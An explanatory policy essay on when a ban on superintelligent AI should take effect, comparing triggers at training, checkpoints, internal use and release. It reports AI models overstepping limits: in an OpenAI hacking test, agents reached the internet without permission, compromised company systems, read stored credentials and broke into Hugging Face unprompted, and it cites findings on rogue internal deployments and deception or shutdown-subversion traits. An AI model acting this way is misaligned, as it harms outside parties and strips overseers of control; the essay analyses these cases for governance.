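# When a ban on superintelligent AI should take effect: at training, at internal use or at release

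## The stages of a model's life and the question of when a ban applies

A ban on superintelligent AI is a proposed law or treaty that would forbid people to build or use an AI system that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Campaigners and researchers have proposed several versions since 2025, and most of the public argument has been about whether a ban is wise at all. Anyone drafting a ban also has to decide when it starts to apply. A developer spends months training a model, tests it, has its own staff use it, and then may sell access to the public. A ban that applies from the first day of training forbids more than one that applies only from the day of sale, even if the two are otherwise worded the same.

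### How a frontier model comes into being

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Nearly all of them are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a loop in which the model makes mistakes on examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce them. After training, the weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. The weights are stored as a file. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts its size at about one terabyte for the leading openly downloadable models, which would fit on an ordinary external drive.

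The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and ten thousand such chips running without pause would need about 28 hours. Several proposals set a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a rule applies, because an inspector can count operations before anyone knows what the model can do.

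The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large amount of text and other data. In the second stage, post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for success at tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in ability over the preceding year came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models larger. A model can therefore acquire a good part of its ability after pretraining, the largest computation, is over.

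Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, which staff can test or use. Testing takes place during and after training. Internal use begins when the developer's staff start working with the model, typically to write code or do research. External release begins when anyone outside the developer gets access, whether a few partners or the whole public.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on the model's abilities and safety tests, gives dates for some of these stages. After pretraining, the model went through substantial post-training. Anthropic took snapshots during this process and also had a "helpful only" version with no safeguards, so one project produced several models, some of them less safe than the one outsiders would see. Early signs during training pointed to very strong abilities, and for the first time Anthropic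 held a 24-hour review before wide use by staff to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. An early version opened to staff on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and the company decided against a general release. It published the card on April 7, six weeks after internal use began, and gave access only to a small number of partners working on cyber defense.

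Training, testing, use and release did not happen in that order here, because staff were using an early version before the final one existed. Release was also gradual. Miotti (2026) recounts in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that Anthropic later gave the public a scaled-back version called Fable 5, then disabled it when the US government barred foreign nationals from using it.

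### The four parts of a prohibition

A prohibition has four parts: the act it forbids, the trigger that puts it into effect, the evidence that the trigger has been met, and the sanction.

> No person may develop a superintelligent system. This section applies to a system from the day its developer first gives anyone outside the company access to it. A system is superintelligent if the Agency's examiners find that it outperforms human experts on the Agency's tests. A developer who breaches this section must delete the system and pay a fine of up to one tenth of the developer's yearly revenue.

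The clause bans developing the system, but it applies only once outsiders have access, relies on the examiners' finding as evidence, and imposes deletion and a fine. A developer may therefore build a superintelligent system, test it and use it for years, provided nobody outside the company has access to it, even though the clause reads at first like a ban on development. Naming the banned act does not settle when the ban applies, and writers on the subject often fail to separate these questions. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), a paper on legal personality, describes an imagined law against the "creation or deployment" of certain systems, two acts that may be months apart.

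Making the ban apply earlier would take more than rewriting the clause's second sentence. If the ban applied from the start of a training run, the examiners would have no model to examine. The drafter would have to rely on evidence available on the first day, such as the planned number of FLOP, or on precursor traits in earlier models, meaning abilities that the law treats as signs of superintelligence or steps towards it. The sanction would also change, from an order to delete a finished model, which is very hard to check, to halting the planned run, which an inspector can do by switching off the chips.

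*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a ban that applies at training. The institute is a Californian group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The agreement would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, so nobody would have to decide whether a given model was superintelligent. To verify compliance, governments would track AI chips and send inspectors to data centers, and they would prohibit clusters larger than 16 high-end chips outside monitored sites. Sanctions would begin with diplomatic and economic pressure and could escalate from there.

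### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban is a one-sentence petition launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work can go ahead safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. A preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The petition now has 71,390 signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The institute's launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses a looser definition, AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, which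 a developer would reach sooner.

The text does not specify the stage at which the ban would apply. "Development" could cover the first day of pretraining, the last week of reinforcement learning or everything up to release. The same institute was more specific in March 2023, when it asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. This time the omission was deliberate. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira, the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark called the vagueness "not a bug, but a feature". He compared the ban to laws against child pornography, where broad agreement on a ban came first and experts then worked out the ages and definitions.

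That is a reasonable way to build a coalition, but it leaves the signatories and their allies with very different laws in mind. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, described the proposal in Hardin's release as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. The blogger thezvi, another signatory, took it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* to forbid any action with "a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence coming into being". On that reading, if sceptics are right that superintelligence is years away, a sensible version would barely affect AI development in the meantime. Scher and colleagues cite the same statement and offer their treaty as an example of what it could mean in practice. The treaty would halt large training runs as soon as governments can agree to do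 so.

The conditions for lifting the ban also raise a timing problem. Dean Ball, Tegmark's opponent in the debate and one of the drafters of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objected above all to a ban "until proven safe". According to thezvi, Ball could not see how existing research would proceed under it. Ball argued in the Shapira debate that nobody can learn by speculation whether superintelligence is safe, and that researchers have to build at least large parts of it in a constrained setting. If that is right, a ban that takes effect early could block the research needed to reach the scientific consensus for lifting it. The reply, which thezvi also reports, is that people do show technologies to be safe before building them. It is unclear how far that applies to a system more capable than its examiners, and thezvi doubts that anyone could strictly prove such a system safe.

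The institute has since moved closer to saying when a ban should apply. In September 2026 its policy director, Brakel (2026), called in *We must pressure AI companies* for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Companies do this work internally, often with models that nobody outside can use. Days earlier, in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, the institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre (2026) had welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions.

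### Too late or too early

Suppose the invented clause is in force and a developer finishes a superintelligent system in March, without breaking the law. In April its staff start using the system for the company's own research. The Agency's examiners have no case until October, when the company offers access to customers. By then, the kind of system the law was meant to prevent has existed for seven months, and been in use for most of them, without the law applying to it. The exposure window is this gap between a dangerous ability first existing in a model and a rule first applying to that model.

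A ban that applied only once the system existed would be of limited help. Barnett points out that ordinary training already spreads many copies of the weights across different chips and saves numerous checkpoints, and that a developer could extract a copy from its own secure hardware more easily than a thief could. A developer that deleted every copy might still be unable to prove it to a rival government. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run, so a government that wanted to stop people using a finished model would have to watch small clusters everywhere. If the model could also do AI research, it could find ways to train its successors with less computation, which would weaken any limit on the size of training runs. David Janků's *Why we should regulate AI before development*, written for the European think tank CFG, adds that models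 can also spread through theft or accident, and cites the unintended spread of Meta's LLaMA model.

Scher and colleagues conclude from this that governments must stop "before dangerous AI systems have been trained". Barnett is one of them, so the two papers are one line of argument. The claims about copying AI models and running them cheaply describe current models and are hard to dispute, but the claim about catastrophe depends on what future models will be able to do.

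The opposite worry also arises because nobody knows at the start of a training run what the model will be able to do. A ban that applies then must rest on a guess, and a cautious guess prohibits a great deal that is harmless. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Neither is close to superintelligence, and both are free to download, yet a company that trained an equivalent model from scratch at the same scale would break the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty's drafters openly accept this drawback, arguing that nobody knows where the dangerous scale begins.

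Ball sees several risks in basing a law on such a guess. A statute broad enough to catch superintelligence, Ball told Shapira, could also forbid a system that solves outstanding problems in mathematics, speeds up many sciences and reasons about law better than any lawyer, without threatening anyone. If only an approved group may do the forbidden research, that group has a monopoly on a very powerful technology. Mistakes in early rules also tend to last. Ball's example is the US Food and Drug Administration, whose trials measure average results over large populations and fit poorly with treatments tailored to one patient. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent, but still held that imposing a speculation on millions of people requires more confidence than acting on it privately.

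The *International AI Safety Report* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma" because acting early risks useless or harmful rules, while waiting for proof leaves people exposed. The two camps weigh these errors differently, partly because they disagree about the odds of catastrophe. When Shapira asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction, Ball said about 0.01 percent, while Tegmark said the probability that humans would lose control without regulation was above 90 percent. Both numbers are personal judgments. The camps also disagree about which mistake people can undo. Barnett considers the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, and argues that governments should act early because the point of no return isn't visible. Ball thinks bad regulation is the mistake that is hard to reverse, and sees the same lack of knowledge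 as a reason to wait.

Tegmark's analogies suggest different times for a ban to take effect. A drug company must satisfy the regulator before it sells a medicine, whereas the builder of a nuclear reactor must show that a meltdown is sufficiently unlikely before construction starts. An untested drug does little harm in a locked warehouse, but a reactor can melt down before its operator sells any electricity. A frontier model that a company runs on its own servers for its own work is closer to the reactor, because it too could do harm before release. That counts against applying the ban only at release, though it does not settle how much earlier the ban should apply.

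There are four candidates for the trigger:

- the start of a training run, before there is any model to test;
- a checkpoint during training, when the developer or an inspector can test a partly trained model;
- internal use, when the developer's staff begin working with the model;
- external release, when anyone outside the developer gets access.

A rule on internal use would have applied to Claude Mythos Preview by February 24, while a rule on release would have applied only when outsiders got access. A rule on release would not apply to a model that its developer never intends to release.

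## Listing the harms that can come before release

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by METR, argues that safety checks before sale fit frontier AI badly. Such checks suit cars and toys, where the buyer is the person at risk. METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, accepts that tests before release prevent many harms, such as criminals using a public model for cyberattacks. But while a powerful model is still inside the company that made it, it can also endanger people who have never used it.

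The essay lists three ways a model could cause harm before release. Someone may steal the weights or training methods and use them to do harm. Employees may misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons, and METR doubts that society wants a few people to decide in secret how to use such a system. The model may also act on goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging AI research, copying its weights to outside computers or winning human supporters. Some of this could happen during training.

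A company can stop outsiders from misusing a model through its service by withdrawing the model from the public, and it can end the risks of internal use by ending that use. METR notes that training is much harder to reverse, because a thief can still take the weights after training has stopped. An order to stop using a model, the natural sanction under a rule on internal use, would therefore address misuse by staff and a model acting on its own goals, but it would leave the risk of theft. Only a rule that applies before the weights exist could prevent all of these harms. METR itself recommended a more modest approach, asking companies to test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use at the latest, and to secure the weights they have before building a stronger model.

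### During training and testing

A model already acts on computers late in training. In reinforcement learning tasks such as writing a program, the developer lets it run code on an isolated computer called a sandbox. Many tests also use sandboxes. If the isolation fails, the model's actions reach real systems, whether or not the company plans to release it.

That happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. The model that did most of it was a research prototype that only a small number of OpenAI staff used. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published the same day give the main dates:

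- May and June: OpenAI starts reinforcement learning on several research models that it does not plan to release, including the prototype.
- Late May: an internal team notices agents communicating with each other and reaching the internet without permission.
- June 27: a security tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace it to the hacking test and advise that the test can continue.
- July 5: responders find that agents have compromised one of OpenAI's own systems and take it offline. Testing resumes on July 7.
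- July 11 to 13: the models break into Hugging Face.
- July 16: Hugging Face announces the intrusion, without knowing whose models were responsible.
- July 19: an alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it finds the link to Hugging Face.
- July 21: OpenAI tells the public.
- July 23 to 25: OpenAI reports that it has locked down the prototype's weights, then stops all training and use of the model. It also delays its other large training runs.

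Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know for about a week that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had made the intrusion public before OpenAI began to look for it.

### When each trigger would have applied

The prototype was far from superintelligent, so a ban on superintelligence would not have forbidden it, whichever trigger the ban used. But the dates show when a rule with each trigger would first have applied to a model developed the same way.

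In a July 28 update to its first public account, OpenAI (2026) described the prototype as internal-only and "never intended for public release", so a rule triggered by external release would never have applied to it. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. OpenAI sells that model, but the agents in the test ran it without the filters and other safeguards that customers get. A rule that required checks only on the version on sale would therefore have missed the version that did the damage.

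A rule triggered by the start of a training run would have applied in May or June, provided it counted reinforcement learning as a training run. The prototype was already in the hacking tests by June 26, so the rule would have taken effect at least two weeks before the break-in, and perhaps two months before. If the rule counted only pretraining and OpenAI pretrained the prototype from scratch, the rule would have applied even earlier. If OpenAI instead started from a base model it already owned, the rule might not have treated the prototype as a new model.

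A rule triggered by a checkpoint could have applied by June 26, fifteen days before the break-in, because OpenAI was then testing a model it had not finished training. However, the break-in happened during the kind of test that such a rule would require. A law that requires tests for dangerous abilities therefore has to specify how developers must isolate the model during those tests, or it will oblige companies to run them unsafely. It also has to specify who decides what to do when something goes wrong. On June 27, OpenAI's own on-call staff had to decide. A duty to report such an alert to an outside examiner would have given someone else the chance to stop the test, though the examiner might have interpreted the alert as the staff did.

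Internal use is the hardest of the four to put a date on. Staff used the prototype for research, but OpenAI's published timeline does not give the day they started. If the rule applied as soon as any employee worked with a model, it would have applied before late July, and possibly before the break-in. If it applied only to wide use by staff, or did not count testing as use, it might never have applied. The most serious events took place in a test, so whether the rule covered them would have depended on whether testing counts as use.

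The first warning signs came from training runs in May. Only the training trigger could have applied before them.

### Dangerous findings from unreleased models

A model under test can also do harm through what it discovers. In November and December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that they had used unreleased models to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. The two findings were separate, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes their disclosure as messy and confusing.

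*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found a theoretical quantum attack on two new cryptography standards. The standards are among the lattice systems governments have chosen to replace older encryption that a large quantum computer could break. Lattice systems depend on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic showed the results to several outside cryptographers on November 16 and published them on November 30, the same day the cryptographers' assessment appeared.

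CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a group of cryptographers who review incidents of this kind, explains that the attack is quasi-polynomial, meaning that its number of steps grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the size of each structured block in the system. Security would therefore grow much more slowly with n than experts had believed. But the US standards keep n at 256 and add more blocks to gain strength, so the result does not directly break them. Even against their smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, and no existing machine could come close to that. The group still expects others to improve the attack soon, and recommends using the highest security level that each application can support.

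The other finding, which the companies have not published, concerns cryptography in use today. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses "in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The public first heard about the findings from the government, on December 2. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

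Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms. Johnson notes that they also haven't said whether the discoveries break these algorithms or only weaken the assumptions behind them, and that alarming rumors spread as a result. Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the experts who know the details have promised secrecy and risk losing access to information about a major event in their field if they speak.

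There are good reasons for that secrecy, since publishing the method would give it to attackers. In its essay, METR argues that the public deserves to know about dangerous abilities in unreleased models, but compares responsible disclosure to the way security researchers withhold news of a software flaw until someone has fixed it. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring the exposure window. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, and they may well have, but without a date of discovery an inspector could not tell whether a rule on internal use or on checkpoints would have applied before the models found them. A rule on release would not have applied, because the companies found the weaknesses before releasing the models.

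The findings also complicate the case for an early ban. The weaknesses had always existed, and someone hostile might have found them first. The companies argue that testing early gives defenders time to act, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A ban on training these models would have left defenders without the warning, at least from this source. The warning's value depends on the companies telling the right people and keeping the details secure until others can change their systems. Deleting the models would no longer help, because some staff would still know the method.

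### In storage

The file that stores a model can still be worth stealing after the company stops training and using the model. Whether a thief can get it depends on the company's security and has little to do with whether the company plans to release the model.

OpenAI's response in July shows how hard it can be to account for every copy of a model. By July 23 its teams reported that they had shut down all work involving the prototype's family of models and locked down the weights. On July 28 the company told the public that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off researchers' access. On July 29 staff found another checkpoint from the same family, which was still handling a little traffic, and shut it down. OpenAI needed almost another week to find this checkpoint on its own machines during an emergency, and outside inspectors would know far less about where to look.

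OpenAI kept the prototype. It moved the model family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the other available copies and began changing the encryption keys. It decides case by case which models its researchers may run again. Keeping the models is reasonable for a company that needs to study what went wrong, but they could still be stolen, and a rule that applied only to models in use would not cover them.

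A model can also weaken the security that protects it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. A thief who wanted the model's weights might start with such credentials.

### In internal use

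Once staff work with a model every day, they can misuse it without having to steal it. They may have access to a version that lacks the refusals and filters built for customers, and whoever misuses it may also know best how to hide it. Neither the Hugging Face incident nor the cryptography findings involved this kind of misuse, and METR's essay argues that it is a danger without citing a case. Anthropic and OpenAI appear to take the danger seriously. In a joint statement, they promise stronger safeguards on internal as well as commercial models, to prevent those models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

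Internal use can also speed up the company's next round of AI research, and it gives the model more chances to act against the company's wishes. According to Wiblin (2026), METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 found that AI models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI could already start small "rogue deployments" (AI systems running inside the company without its permission) but could not yet keep them going for long without someone noticing.

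METR also counts secrecy about an internal model as a harm to outsiders, even when nobody misuses the model. Its example is an image generator without safeguards that can make convincing photographs of any scene. If only the developer knows that the model exists, other people will probably believe a shocking picture that they could otherwise have doubted. The same reasoning applies to a model that can find flaws in software, since operators who do not know about it have less reason to hurry their repairs.

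### Small harms and disabled safeguards

A skeptic could accept all of this and still doubt that it matters much, because the damage so far has been limited. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. The US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat from the cryptography findings. On this view, harm still becomes large at release, because a public model can reach millions of people.

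The damage to Hugging Face was real but modest, and the company recovered quickly. Agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Forlini reports that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, another research organization, found that about 700 agents took part. As evidence for a ban on superintelligence, the incident is useful mainly because it shows that a model can attack outsiders before release and that its developer may learn of the attack a week later. Any estimate of how much worse a far more capable model would be is an extrapolation, and a company's defenses may improve as its models do.

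The more technical complaint is that the models ran without their safeguards, which OpenAI had turned off to measure how capable they were. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting the same hacking tasks. That rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate should be read with some caution, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident and using what it found to improve its monitoring.

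These figures are good evidence about ChatGPT but weaker evidence about the period before release, when developers often run models without the product's safeguards. To learn the worst a model can do, a company has to remove the restrictions that would hide it. Anthropic similarly kept a version of Claude Mythos Preview with no safeguards. The first signs at OpenAI also came from training runs, before the hacking tests that ended in the break-in. Still, the figures suggest that better monitoring and isolation could prevent many such incidents with fewer drawbacks than a ban, at least while models are no more capable than these.

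On July 19, a different internal OpenAI model also gained administrator access to company systems in a separate test. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models hacked real systems during tests before release.

Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 and named the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. Developers would have to report only certain serious events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, and only if these happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach happened during structured testing, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report. If a ban on superintelligence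 contained the same exemption, a developer could avoid the ban for as long as it described its work with the system as testing.

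## Deciding what the ban names: the finished system or the signs that lead to it

A definition can delay a ban as effectively as an exemption for testing. Suppose a law with no exemptions reads "No person may develop superintelligence." Prosecutors could not enforce it on the first day of a training run, even though it appears to apply then, because they could not show that an untrained network outperforms people at almost everything. They could prove a violation only once the system was finished, when the developer already had what the law was supposed to prevent.

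This law names the finished system and defines it by what it can do. A drafter could instead name precursor traits, or a measurable proxy that tends to rise with the danger, such as the FLOP used in training. The choice changes the earliest date on which anyone can prove a violation, even if every version forbids "developing".

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) uses all three kinds of definition. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), but anyone drafting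 a ban will face the same problems of wording.

### The finished system

The Sanders bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system counts as superintelligence if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The ban could therefore apply to a model that was poor at law and history but extraordinarily good at designing viruses.

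The ban's human-performance threshold seems to have risen between the bill's announcement and its introduction. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the ban to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Press accounts of the introduced bill mention only systems that exceed it. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI that equals human reasoning. If Brockman was right, the "match" wording could have applied to a model that was already released.

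Even if the definition uses "exceed", somebody has to choose the tasks and the people to compare the system with. A system might beat the average adult at most office work and still lose to specialists, and two agencies with different lists of tasks could reach opposite findings about it. It is harder still to prove that a system meets the description based on destroying humanity, because nobody can run the test. Examiners could measure parts of the ability, such as hacking or biological design, but would have to infer the rest.

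### The case against defining a ban by its outcome

A lawyer could object that a ban on the finished system would be hard to enforce in time, because a prosecutor has to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and one element here is an ability that does not exist until the developer has succeeded. Acting after the fact is acceptable for most crimes, since punishing one thief discourages others. But if the people who fear superintelligence are right, the system might escape control before a court heard the first case, so the ban would be weakest in the situation that justifies it.

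A ban on the finished system would also be hard to follow for developers who want to obey the law. A company lawyer deciding in January whether a planned training run is legal would have to predict what the model will be able to do in June. Cautious companies would stop early, while bolder ones would carry on and no court could correct them in time. American courts can also strike down a criminal statute that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids, and a ban with a threshold that nobody can locate in advance would be open to that challenge.

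Other laws about dangerous things avoid these difficulties by naming an earlier condition that someone can measure. Most US states punish driving with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent or more, whether or not the driver hits anyone. International nuclear inspectors treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and they don't have to show that the plutonium's owner was about to build one.

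The nuclear comparison is less helpful than it looks because physicists know how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows which abilities, or how much computation, come just before superintelligence. A precise line in the wrong place would give developers a lawful route around the ban. Companies can also design their work to stay just under a numerical limit, but a rule against any system that exceeds people at most tasks is harder to avoid because it applies however they build the system.

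Outcome definitions also make it politically easier to agree on a ban before settling its details, as Tegmark wanted for the petition. A criminal statute must either contain those details or give an agency the power to set them before anyone faces prison. The Sanders-Casar bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence partly to set them.

### Attempt and recklessness

Criminal law can punish people before a banned outcome occurs, and the sponsors use two ways of doing this. The penalties in their September 3 summary would apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the prohibitions. People could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face "the corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves them. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

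In American law, an attempt generally requires an intention to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. If a company's board paper described the next training run as the one meant to produce superintelligence, a prosecutor could bring a case on the day the run began, whether or not it succeeded. But the case would depend on intent, so two companies could carry out identical runs and only the one that had stated its aim would be guilty. A developer that only wants "the next model" is not attempting to build superintelligence, and once the law passed, few companies would describe their plans in any other way.

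The bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which Del Schlangen listed among the bill's problems in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026. A person acts recklessly by knowingly ignoring a serious and unjustified risk. For a drafter concerned with timing, covering recklessness is one of the bill's more useful features, because a developer who knew that a run had a substantial chance of producing a banned system could not escape the penalties by saying it had hoped for something weaker.

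A recklessness standard still doesn't make the rule apply from the start of training. There is normally no crime until the banned system exists, and American courts generally don't recognize attempts based on recklessness alone. A developer could therefore recklessly risk building the banned system, end up with an ordinary model and have broken no rule. Recklessness also depends on what the developer knew, so a company that tests its models carefully collects evidence against itself, while one that avoids testing can plead ignorance. The law can address this by requiring tests, or by stating that deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge, as American courts already hold in drug cases.

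### "Can easily be modified"

The summary extends the definition to a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the banned abilities. The same phrase appears in the definition of superintelligence in an earlier proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which AGORA, an online archive of AI law, reproduces.

If the ban names only the finished system, a developer could stop one step short of the threshold and keep the result. The missing step might be a few weeks of reinforcement learning, or the removal of safeguards that make the model refuse certain tasks. If the ban also names the signs that lead to superintelligence, it can apply to a checkpoint that is not yet superintelligent, so a developer could violate it as early as training.

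"Easily" has no obvious measure, since a change that takes one laboratory an afternoon may be beyond everyone else. The most direct way to prove that a model can easily become superintelligent is to make the change, but that would create the banned system. Examiners would have to rely on evidence from similar models or smaller changes.

The phrase also makes the law's scope change over time. As post-training gets cheaper and better, people can do more with an old model, so a model that was legal when its developer finished it could become illegal without any change to its weights. A company can then withdraw the model from its own servers, but not the copies that people have already downloaded. A drafter could limit the assessment to methods known on a certain date, though this would leave a gap if a much better method appeared later. The drafter could instead give people time to delete their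 copies.

### Six traits and four verbs

The bill's other device is the "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Reason, the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Schlangen's article and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them identify five:

- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development;
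- circumventing restrictions to hack into computers;
- helping someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions.

The sponsors' September 3 announcement also mentioned subverting shutdown commands as an ability the ban should reach, and that may be the sixth.

Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy, internally or externally, a system that displays any one of these traits. These verbs cover nearly every stage at which a model can do harm before release. "Possess" covers a checkpoint in storage, even if its developer has stopped training and using it. "Deploy internally" covers a research prototype that the company never means to sell. "Fund" covers investors, who may have invested before any training began.

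The list of verbs doesn't settle the date, however, because none of these acts breaks the rule until the system displays a trait. A prosecutor therefore needs a test result or an incident as evidence of the trait. In practice, the precursor ban would apply from the first checkpoint at which someone noticed the trait. That could be months before superintelligence, but it would still be after training had begun.

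A criminal statute should say whether the six traits in the definition are a complete list or only examples. If the list is complete, a developer knows what to test for. If the traits are only examples, anything that "could lead to" superintelligence is illegal, and researchers disagree about what that includes. Better memory might qualify, as might the ability to work for a week without supervision.

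### Whether the ban covers models already in use

The bill's sponsors have come close to saying that it would ban today's AI. According to Reason, they said when they introduced it that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list. Schlangen concludes that, on the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw the AI that leading laboratories develop today.

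The evidence that AI is automating or greatly accelerating research is strong but leaves room for argument. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the British AI governance institute GovAI, cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely finished research tasks that would take staff days. METR has estimated that Anthropic's models were recently improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. Schlangen accepts that people could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that no adverb qualifies "automate" in the text.

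A defense lawyer would focus on the bill's reference to automating "the process" of research, because a system that does a quarter of the work has not obviously automated the process. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that handing tasks to AI is different from automating them. He adds that automating every task would still not automate the whole process, because people do work between the tasks that nobody can easily specify. In Anthropic's chart, the share of work at the highest level of automation was still zero.

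The other traits leave less room for argument. The Hugging Face break-in fits the hacking trait on any ordinary reading. Almost every fluent chatbot can write a convincing lie when a user asks for one, so "deceive humans" could include systems that nobody thinks of as steps towards superintelligence, unless the bill counts only deception on the system's own initiative. Read literally, the ban very probably covers leading models already in use, and perhaps many less capable ones.

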